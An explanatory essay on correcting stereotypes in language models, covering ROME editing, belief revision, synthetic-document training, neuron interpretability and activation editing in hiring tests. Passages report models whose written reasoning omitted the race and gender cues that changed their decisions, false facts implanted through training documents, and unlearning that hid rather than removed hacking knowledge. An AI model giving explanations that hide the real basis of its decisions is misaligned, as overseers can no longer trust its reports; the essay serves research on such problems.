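If a hospital's staff database lists a nurse's sex wrongly, a clerk can correct that one field, and every report that draws on it will then be right. A language model has no such field. Its tendency to write "she" after "nurse" comes from calculations across the whole network, and the same weights help produce its answers about uniforms, night shifts and Florence Nightingale. The bias a model shows also depends on how somebody asks, which would not happen if it came from a single stored field. GPT-4 answered nearly all of the direct questions in the BBQ benchmark correctly, yet it put every unpleasant word with "black" in the word-sorting task.

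Developers can still try to rewrite an association in the weights. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of model editing on plain facts, such as where a building stands. It works surprisingly well on those, and how it works explains much of why stereotypes are harder to edit.

### Where a network recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. For every token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it. The attention part of the layer brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. The feed-forward part multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. The function's outputs are the activations of the layer's neurons.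 In effect, each neuron has its own fixed vector, which the layer adds to the hidden state in proportion to the neuron's activation.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle", and recorded all its activations. They then reran the prompt with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one hidden state to its original value, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

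Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve what the model has learned about a subject, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the prompt.

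This location is surprisingly precise, but unlike a row in a database, it is shared by every subject the model reads about. The second matrix in one of these layers has about ten million weights, and the model uses all of them for each subject.

### How ROME overwrites a fact

Meng and colleagues then built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which treats that second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key, k, is the list of neuron activations when the network reaches the end of the subject's name. The value, v, is what the layer adds to the hidden state. Multiplying W by k gives v, so Wk = v, and the same matrix has to do this for every key.

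To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs its key, k\*. It gets this by averaging the activations over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". Next it searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model predict "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the thing remains a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that k\* produces v\*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible overall:

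Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The edit is v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the output the developer wants and the layer's current output. C is a covariance matrix that describes which keys are common, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia. The update has rank one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows how this affects other keys. Let W be the identity matrix, so that every key comes out unchanged. The developer wants (1, 0) to give (1, 1) instead of (1, 0), so the edit is (0, 1). If C is also the identity, the update adds 1 to the bottom-left entry of W and changes nothing else in it. The key (1, 0) now gives (1, 1). The key (0, 1), which is at a right angle to it, gives the same output as before. But the key (0.8, 0.6) now gives (0.8, 1.4) instead of (0.8,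 0.6). Its output has moved by 0.8 of the edit, because the dot product of the two keys is 0.8.

The covariance matrix C is meant to limit this. Suppose the key (0.8, 0.6) is very common in text, so that C has the rows (6.76, 4.32) and (4.32, 4.24).

| Key | Shift when C is the identity | Shift when (0.8, 0.6) is common |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.19 |
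| (0, 1) | 0 | −1.02 |

The shifts are expressed as fractions of the edit. The formula now protects the common key much better, but it does so by moving the output for (0, 1), which was previously unaffected, by slightly more than the whole edit in the opposite direction. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which gives the formula far more room to put the disturbance where few keys lie. The same tradeoff still applies, and because the sample comes from Wikipedia, the least protected subjects are those whose keys least resemble the ones common there.

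ROME did well when Meng and colleagues tested it on 7,500 false facts. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle, the old answer should remain more probable, and it did in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small amount of new text, inserted the new answer about as well, but the figure for neighbouring subjects fell to 40.4%.

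The same experiments showed the limits of editing. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, a plausible guess for a famous doctor but not part of the edit. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit. Meng and colleagues offered ROME as a way to study how models store facts, not as a maintenance tool, and had not tried it on other kinds of learned belief.

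### Why a stereotype fits the method badly

ROME needs a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in" and "Seattle". An edit could use "nurse" as the subject and "she" as the object, but the same stereotype also affects sentences about someone in scrubs, a carer on a night shift or a student on a nursing course, and each of these phrases has its own key. Even a phrase that doesn't describe the person can trigger the stereotype. Chen and colleagues shifted a model's guess about a person's gender by having the person walk past a flower shop. Edits also work in only one direction, so changing what follows "nurse" would leave the model just as likely to complete "She works as a" with "nurse".

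The Space Needle is in Seattle in every ordinary sentence, but the right pronoun for a nurse depends on the other words, so there is no single correct answer to put into the model. ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, searches for a value that makes one answer as likely as possible. Using it to replace "she" with "he" would produce a model that treats nurses as men. The mathematics would allow a different target, such as equal chances for both words, but that is right only when the text leaves the matter open. In "The nurse rubbed his eyes before ___ went home", the model should write "he" nearly every time.

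Spillover is also harder to judge when the edit targets a bias rather than a fact. Editing the Space Needle's location should not change the location of any other building, but a developer who edits "nurse" would probably want "midwife" and "carer" to change somewhat and "nun" not to change at all. The keys for all of these words may overlap, and the overlap doesn't show which changes the developer wants.

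Researchers can still find the parts of a network that contribute to a stereotype. Vig and colleagues identified neurons behind gendered assumptions, using a technique related to the tracing method of Meng and colleagues, who credit their method partly to that earlier work. But the network has no place where a developer could write in the correct answer.

### Which other answers should change

Even for a simple fact, it can be unclear what a successful edit would look like. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve open problems, several of which philosophers have debated for decades in the study of belief revision. One is that a new fact rarely settles how all related beliefs should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come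 from somewhere else. If it learns that a newly discovered animal has a backbone, it should adjust the chance that the animal is venomous, but even experts would struggle to say by how much.

The same difficulty arises with bias, where it also has a moral side. Suppose a developer edits a model so that an engineer is as likely to be a woman as a man. A perfectly consistent model would then also revise what it writes about engineering schools in the 1950s, pay gaps, and the reasons for scholarships aimed at girls. The developer doesn't want those changes, only a model that retains the fact that most engineers have been men but doesn't treat the next engineer as a man by default. This requires changing how the model uses a fact while leaving the fact in place, and model editing has no standard way to specify that.

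Hase and colleagues also question whether a language model has beliefs to edit. Its training text comes from millions of authors who disagree, and it can continue a 1950s office novel as readily as a modern personnel handbook. On one view, the model only simulates whichever author the context suggests, so a developer who edits "its" belief about secretaries has not specified whose belief should change. On another view, the model is a passive store of text, so there is no reason to expect it to be consistent. But post-training pushes models towards truthful, consistent answers, which makes it more reasonable to speak of a model's own beliefs. Hase and colleagues leave open how strong this effect is.

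A model also may not have learned how to revise its beliefs. Pretraining rewards it for predicting fixed text, and post-training relies on a fixed set of ratings. Neither gives it practice in updating related answers when it receives a new fact. A few training steps that make a singer's new album title more likely are just more next-word prediction, and Hase and colleagues see little reason to expect them to make the model revise its other answers sensibly.

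It is also unclear which output to correct. A model can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing that it is 80% sure, and changing one need not change the other. Explicit and implicit bias seem to be separate in much the same way. A model can state that nurses may be of any gender and still write "she" in 94% of its stories about nurses, and changing the statement may well leave the stories unchanged.

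To measure how far edits spread, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In this world, some properties made others more likely. For example, where people had studied affected their probable occupation. The researchers trained a small model (83 million weights) on simple sentences about the world. They also calculated the probabilities a perfectly consistent reasoner would hold after each edit.

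The model got the edited sentence right every time. When an edit should also have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. For example, one edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different university, which in this world made her more likely to be a politician than a Hollywood producer, but the model didn't update her occupation to match. The edits still looked excellent by the usual measure of side effects, because answers about other people hardly changed.

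A model this small lacks the basic logical ability of larger ones, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. They used a light form of fine-tuning instead of ROME, though other researchers had found the two competitive. They think model editing is worth pursuing but complain that the field has not settled what it is trying to achieve. For instance, nearly all its tests replace a true answer with a false one, although earlier work had found that it is harder to correct a model's mistakes, which is what a developer who wants to remove a bias needs to do.

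### What tougher tests found

Larger models have the same problem. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine recent editing methods, most of them derived from ROME, on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, making 2,000 edits per dataset. One edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models then completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they also tended to give the same answer after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

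On the dataset that contains this example, the edited Llama 3 model gave the new answer to 96–98% of the ordinary prompts and 67–77% of those with "not". This test alone is weaker than it looks because Darrieux was French, so "English" correctly completes the sentence with "not", and an unedited model might have chosen it too. On one of the four datasets, the edited model gave the new answer to fewer than 10% of the prompts with "not".

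In the reverse experiment, which is harder to explain away, Liu and colleagues edited the model with sentences like "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English", then asked what her language was. On the same dataset, Llama 3 gave the denied answer in 76–86% of cases. The edit seems to have tied "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words between them. One would expect this from a method that changes the output at the subject's last token, before the network has processed "is not".

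They also presented the edited facts as statements and had the models judge them true or false. On the same dataset, the edited Qwen2.5 model produced the new answer for 65–94% of facts, depending on the method, but judged only 27–37% of the matching statements correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. The old fact evidently survived somewhere and came back when the question took another form. This is worrying for anyone trying to correct a bias, because biases already differ so much from one form of question to another.

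Other researchers have used editing to change behaviour instead of facts, mainly to stop models from answering harmful requests. ROME doesn't suit this because a request for help hacking a cash machine doesn't correspond to a single fact. A method called DINM compares the network's activations for a safe and an unsafe answer, finds where they differ most, and changes the weights there. Early reports were good, but they relied on automatic safety classifiers.

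Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, read the answers and found that some edited models wrote text like "Car. Car. Car. Car.", which the classifier had labelled safe. In a test with 50 harmful prompts, DINM at a strong setting removed nearly all the unsafe answers from six models, but three of them (Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral) produced almost nothing but repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable damage. Gentler settings caused less repetition but left more harmful answers.

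Dong and colleagues then counted repetitive answers as failures along with unsafe ones, and chose the best settings for each model. They edited ten harmful behaviours one after another, testing all ten after each edit. Llama 2 was the only model in which failures fell steadily, as they would if the effects of the edits added up. In three models repetition increased sharply, and in Ministral the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers became more common. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit.

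Dong and colleagues also tested edits in nine languages. When the edit and the test were in the same language, only the combination of Qwen2-7B and DINM worked consistently, and the other models did particularly badly in Bengali and Hindi. Edits made in English mostly failed to carry over to other languages, with Qwen2-7B again the main exception.

These experiments concern harmful instructions, so the numbers don't measure stereotypes, but stereotypes would probably be a harder case. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* covered 106 occupations, and editing each one separately would take far more than eight edits, even before starting on nationality, religion or age. A degraded model could also pass a bias test for the wrong reason, since a model that writes "car" after every prompt has no gender gap.

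### Teaching a belief with documents

Researchers can still change a model's beliefs, though. The best results come from training on large amounts of text, without trying to find the right weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they prepared a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote documents from that world, such as news stories, textbook passages and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

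They compared this synthetic document training with AlphaEdit, a recent descendant of ROME, and with prompting. For the prompting, they had a Claude model write 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible and used the one that worked best. They then used three tests of the model's behaviour and activations to judge whether it "believed" a fact.

The first was generality, or whether the model used the fact when nobody mentioned it. Slocum and colleagues had the model write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models that had learned from documents generally gave answers consistent with 450°F, and so did the prompted ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often getting one aspect of the false fact into the model without the rest.

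Researchers tested how well the implanted beliefs held up when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while most beliefs learned from training documents survived. In a separate experiment, letting a reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens before it answered made almost no difference.

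In the last test, Slocum and colleagues examined internal representations using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's activations. They trained the probes to tell true statements from false ones on unrelated general knowledge, then applied them to the implanted facts. After document training, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. Prompting had much the same effect. They then trained stricter probes whose training data included other implanted facts, both true and false. These caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, which were about recent events.

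Document training did worst on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text stating that law, it identified the law as false. So even the most effective method can leave a model giving inconsistent answers when the new belief conflicts with too much of what it has already learned.

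Their study is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model's beliefs can't be changed, and it fits the results of *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding documents changed a model's behaviour more than filtering did. But it is of limited help with stereotypes. The claim that half of all nurses are men conflicts with employment statistics, novels and news reports throughout the corpus, so a belief in it may be as brittle as the implanted belief about gravity. A model can easily accept that men and women make equally good nurses, but a modern chatbot already says so when asked and still refers to a nurse as "she". Slocum and colleagues also note that they studied isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or judgements about what is right.

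An alternative that would take less compute is to supply beliefs through the prompt as needed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model on documents so that it accepts whatever facts appear in a marked block of its instructions. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs were less stable in long arguments than those from full document training.

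### From stated views to behaviour

A developer who wants to reduce bias cares more about how a model handles a CV than about what it states. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compared two ways of getting from a model's statements to its behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The training changed the models' answers to political questions most, and changed their answers on broader subjects less the further those subjects were from politics. It also affected their behaviour on a separate task that measures gender bias.

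In the other experiment, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly about these subjects, but not their behaviour on practical tasks or their answers to loosely related questions.

This seems to contradict Slocum and colleagues' finding that models did use their new beliefs in practical tasks. Both results could be right. A cake recipe has to include an oven temperature, so a new belief about the temperature shows up in the recipe. Few tasks require a view on factory farming, and a fact about it doesn't determine what to do. Stereotypes are closer to the factory farming case. A model can accept that women are good engineers and still rank two candidates as before, because that fact doesn't determine which one to recommend.

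Training a model on conversations that express a viewpoint can also change its behaviour, which is more encouraging for developers, but the spread is hard to steer. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer sports teams from the American coasts and another to prefer teams from the South, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers moved far from the original model's, but usually in similar directions and with no clear lean to the left or right. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that examples in a prompt can indicate how widely an ideology will spread across subjects, but that fine-tuning makes the effect larger and extreme results more likely. A developer who trains away one bias should therefore test for others that the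 training data never mentioned.

### Do readable neurons help?

Bias might be easier to correct if researchers could see what each part of a network does. For years, many doubted that individual neurons could be interpreted. One well-known neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. If this were common, adjusting a neuron to correct one thing would often break something unrelated.

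In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata blames the tangled neurons in that early image network mainly on its design and on weak tools, and finds that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, but other work supports parts of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can trace a model's computations through about as few neurons as features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues describe neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarise.

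*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, puts Cammarata's central estimate at about 90% of neurons having one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. inneratom-ai also measured how many neurons could be switched off for each token in 23 open models before predictions became 2.9% worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest only 21.5%. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many for each token. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, someone who wants to correct a single association has more neurons to check in a larger model.

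*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread widely, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model answered a factual question incorrectly. Most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person can read how the model arrives at it even though no single neuron holds it.

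One of their examples shows why a neuron's output is easier to read than to correct. A neuron in Llama 3.1 adds the name "John" when the text concerns the author of the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Weakening the neuron to change what the model writes about the password program would risk damaging what it writes about the Bible. A neuron that adds "she" after "nurse" might well do the same after "queen" and "Marie Curie", where "she" is correct. The bias would then lie in when and how strongly the neuron activates, which depends on many neurons in earlier layers.

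Better tools could still show whether an edit removed something from a model or only hid it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test of the finished model's answers could easily miss this, much as the safety classifier missed the repetition in the study by Dong and colleagues.

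Shone and Dunlap also found that steering a model with a neuron's output vector changed its behaviour about as well as steering with trained vectors. This steering adjusts the model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. A developer can use the same approach to try to remove the signal of a person's group before it affects the answer.

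## Changing how a model represents social groups

Before developers can remove the signal of a person's group from a network's activations, they have to find it. The usual approach treats a concept such as gender as a direction. A layer's activations for one token form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for texts about women and texts about men tend to differ by roughly the same shift, that shift is the gender direction, and developers can try to remove it. Both this approach and the main objection to it predate chatbots.

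### Gender as a direction among words

Before transformers, many language programs relied on word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that often appear near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied an embedding trained on Google News articles. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gave nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", which is why such embeddings can solve analogies. The result was also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". When they ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he", homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protégé were at the "he" end.

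Counting word pairs would have given a different result, because "male nurse" is several times as common in text as "female nurse". Writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "she" than to "he", because it reflects all the words that appear around "nurse".

Bolukbasi and colleagues set the component along the gender direction to zero for every word except those whose meaning includes gender, such as "queen" and "brother". As a result, "nurse" ended up equally far from "he" and "she". The change also weakened some indirect associations. Before it, "receptionist" was one of the five occupations closest to "softball" as opposed to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of that link to gender. Afterward, "receptionist" was no longer in the top five.

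Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias remained. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had a program sort them into two clusters without information about gender. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the remedy. A classifier trained on 1,000 of the adjusted words then predicted the original gender of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. Removing one direction out of 300 barely changes most distances between words, so words that a stereotype had placed close together stayed close.

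These figures somewhat overstate how much prejudice survived, because the most strongly gendered words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", whose link with women isn't really a stereotype. But Gonen and Goldberg got similar results for a second debiasing method, and their warning was sound. A program that screens CVs could learn to prefer men from the patterns that remain, even if no word in a CV is closer to "he" than to "she".

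### Setting a direction to its midpoint

In a language model, the activations for "nurse" depend on the text before it, so a developer can target what the network represents about one particular person. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with a method called affine concept editing. They ran a model on short texts that described people of different races and genders, and averaged each layer's activations for each group. Subtracting one group's average from the other's, and dividing each number by its usual spread, gave a direction, which they rescaled to a length of 1. Call it u. The target, b, is halfway between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model runs, every activation vector v becomes

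v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The dot product v·u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose u is (1, 0), and one group averages 3 along it and the other 1, so b is 2. The activation (3, 1) has position 3, which is 1 above b, so the formula subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (2, 1). The activation (1, 1) also becomes (2, 1). If two job candidates differ only along u, the rest of the network receives the same numbers for both. If the second number also differs between the groups, that difference remains, which is a simple case of Gonen and Goldberg's objection.

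Setting the component to zero, as in the word embeddings, would turn both activations into (0, 1). This removes the difference just as well, but the later layers may never have received a value like 0 in that component. When Karvonen and Marks tried this method, two models from Google's Gemma 3 family stopped giving usable answers.

### A hiring test with realistic prompts

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model to ignore race and gender was enough to make it fair in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks repeated such a test with 111 real CVs from the IT sector, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model played a recruiter and answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get an interview. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness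 principles. In this setting, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by at most about two percentage points.

The next prompts included details a real employer would give, such as the company's name, its location and passages about its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap in Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion weights, grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the commercial models reasoned in writing before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap was 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points for a single instruction.

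Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so that language does not seem to be the main cause. They showed that the instructions fail but did not establish exactly why. A plausible reason is that an instruction leaves the information about the candidate's group in the activations and relies on the model to disregard it, and whether the model does so depends on the rest of the prompt.

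The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Outsiders can't alter the activations of commercial models, so Karvonen and Marks tested the internal remedy on four open ones. It typically reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of invented scenarios, but they worked on real CVs, even when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Without the remedy, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, a bias that removing names from CVs would not have prevented.

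Changing how the models represented social groups lowered their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by 0.1 percentage points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2, and 1.1 and 3.7 for the two Gemma 3 models. In the simple tests, where there had been little bias to begin with, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

This is the best evidence that an internal remedy can work, because the edits worked on data very different from the texts used to find the directions. However, the test covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts had no detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to make decisions fair, and they accept that the model may still associate nurses with women. The gender edit would probably cause trouble if left on while a model writes fiction, since the model has to keep track of who is "he" and who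 is "she".

One advantage of the midpoint is that the developer doesn't need to know which group a model favours, which can change from one model to the next. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models, with more than 24,000 paired job postings for each. Among OpenAI's models, the 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.1 points, the 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and the 2026 model showed no significant gap. A developer who had corrected the 2023 model with a fixed push towards Black candidates, and kept that push for the 2024 model, would have made the 2024 model less fair.

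A name may also affect a decision through directions other than race and gender. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise, and pushing activations along it changed hiring rates in every model tested. If a name makes a candidate look less expert to the model, some of that effect could remain after removing the race and gender directions. The small gaps left in the CV experiment suggest that this effect mattered little there, but it could matter more in other tasks.

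### Fixes that don't carry over

Removing individual neurons has produced less encouraging results. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 what first offer a user should make to a named person selling one of ten goods, such as a car or a piano. They used 64 names and collected 100 answers for each. The suggested offers averaged 0.59 standard deviations lower for sellers with Black-associated names.

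They then scored how much each neuron contributed to the network's computation on each prompt. They pruned a neuron, fixing its activation at zero, if it was among the top 40% for Black-associated names but not among the top 35% for white-associated ones. They did the same with attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part. To test how well the fix generalized, they chose what to prune using prompts increasingly unlike the one they tested it on.

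| Prompts used to choose what to prune | Gap after pruning neurons | Gap after pruning attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts about services, leisure and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Intervening on neurons chosen from a prompt removed almost all of the gap on that same prompt, but neurons chosen from prompts on other subjects removed only a little over a third of it. Ma and colleagues describe this as a fix for financial decisions that transfers poorly to commercial transactions, although the experiment pooled prompts about services, leisure and finance. They conclude that racial bias in the model is partly a general concept and partly specific to each context, with no universal "bias neuron".

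Part of the drop may come from the method. A neuron counted only if it met the rule in all nine prompts, and fewer neurons do so when the prompts cover varied subjects, so the fix based on the most varied prompts involved the fewest neurons. Still, the neurons selected for each of the other subjects overlapped with those for purchases by only about 12–16%.

The directions of Karvonen and Marks may have transferred when these neurons did not because editing a direction adjusts only one component of the activations, while pruning switches off everything a neuron does. A direction can also draw on small contributions from thousands of neurons. But the two experiments also tested different kinds of transfer. The invented scenarios used to find the directions already included hiring decisions, and the test was about hiring too. It is unknown whether the same directions would even out the offers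 for a piano. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan to erase race from two small models, which roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the wording of the prompts changed.

Ma and colleagues conclude that some of the legal liability for discrimination should fall on the company that uses a model for a particular purpose, because it knows the context. However, that company often rents the model over the internet and can't access its neurons or activations. It can test for bias in its own setting, but it would need the developer's help to apply this kind of fix.

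### Side effects on other groups

A fix for one bias can also make another worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2026) applied four techniques to ten models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. It targeted one kind of bias at a time (race, religion, gender or profession), then tested the model for all four kinds.

They used StereoSet, a benchmark that follows an opening such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" with three possible sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and one that is irrelevant. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage of items for which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence than to the one that goes against the stereotype. The ideal is 50. The language score, L, is the percentage for which it assigns at least one of those two sentences a higher probability than the irrelevant one. The combined score is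 L × min(S, 100 − S)/50. A model with L = 90 and S = 60 gets 72. If a fix lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 78, the combined score falls to 70.2, even though the model has become less stereotyped.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. For untargeted biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of cases. One run aimed at race raised the stereotype score for religion by 23 points, and another lowered it by nearly 14.

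As the worked example shows, a worse combined score can mean that a model has become less coherent rather than more prejudiced. The religion test had only 78 items, so one changed answer moves its score by 1.3 points. The researchers also removed bias directions at full strength, by setting them to zero, to provoke side effects, and did not try the gentler midpoint method. Zeroing the direction in a single late layer reduced the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, compared with 72.5% for BiasEdit, which changes weights.

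The study therefore shows that crude edits often spill over, but not that a gain for one group requires a loss for another. The "no free lunch" in its title refers to a theorem about optimisation, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't formally apply to bias. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) reports the related problem that steering models towards personas redistributes bias rather than reducing it. Karvonen and Marks measured only racial and gender bias, so they would have missed any effect of their edit on bias involving age or religion.

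### Making a model more aware of race

Some researchers have instead reduced bias by strengthening what a model represents about race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 before and after post-training. When the models were asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to negative words, guilt and weapons, post-training reduced the biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the models had to pair the words themselves, the share of pairings that linked "black" to those concepts rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random pairing would give 50%.

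The explanation seems to be that "black" and "white" are also colours. Using the smaller Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, Sun and colleagues took the activations for these words from the pairing prompts and inserted them into a question that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. Activations from the post-trained model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the pretrained model did not strongly favour either. When the pairing task used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the large post-trained model's rate fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues infer that post-training taught the model to avoid racial stereotypes, but that it does so only when it represents the words as being about race.

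The researchers tested this by restoring the racial meaning of "black" and "white" in the model's representations. They recorded the small model's activations for the two words in the text "Race: black and white" and substituted them in the pairing prompts, which cut the biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in the early layers. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms cut the rate to 42.4%. Some fine-tuned versions gave no clear answer to about 17% of questions in tests of explicit bias, up from 0.7%. Fine-tuning only the early layers kept this to 3.7%.

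If a model represents "black" as a colour, it may associate the word with "unpleasant" more because of phrases like "a black mood" than because of anything about people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly take it as racial, which is a defensible but broad criterion. They tested only Llama 3, but their result also makes it harder to interpret the experiment in which GPT-4 paired every unpleasant word with "black".

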